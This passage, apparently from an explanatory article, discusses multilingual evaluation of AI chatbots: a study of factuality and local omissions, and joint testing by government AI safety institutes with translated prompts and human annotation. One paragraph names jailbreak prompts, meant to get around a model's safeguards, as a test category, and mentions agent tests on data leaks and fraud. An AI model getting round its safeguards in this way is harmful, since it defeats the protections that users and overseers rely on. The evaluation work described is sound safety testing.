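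Dragomir and colleagues link the lower scores partly to a shortage of international and English-language coverage. Their results don't fit that pattern neatly, because Egypt and Brazil scored highest for factuality. Some evaluators may also have marked more strictly than others, so small gaps between countries don't mean much. More importantly for the language question, the evaluators asked in both English and local languages, but the study doesn't report separate scores for each. It can show that chatbots omit things that matter locally, but not whether they would mention the hospital fires if asked in Romanian. Scoring the two sets separately would have answered that at little extra cost.

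Government institutes can share the work of translation and marking. Their network began with a pilot that included a general-knowledge benchmark in 14 languages, according to a document from NIST, the US standards agency. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that experts in the languages helped find errors in the automated grading. In the much larger ten-language exercise by Vij and colleagues, institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia translated more than 6,000 prompts, gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had people annotate the answers.

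More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in content rather than annotators' subjective judgements, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere. But the method was slow and laborious. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of it. Most languages had few annotators, and the published results rest on a single run per language. By the time the results appeared, developers had released much stronger models.

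The exercise also tested safety rather than political topics. Its five categories were privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The network's third exercise tested AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

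Marking political answers would be awkward for the institutes. Japan and South Korea both took part in the ten-language exercise, and both claim the Liancourt Rocks, a group of islets between the two countries. Neither government could credibly mark a chatbot's answer about who owns the islets. The institutes could still supply the translations, annotation guides and software, much of which they have already made public, and leave the marking to panels of independent experts from both countries.
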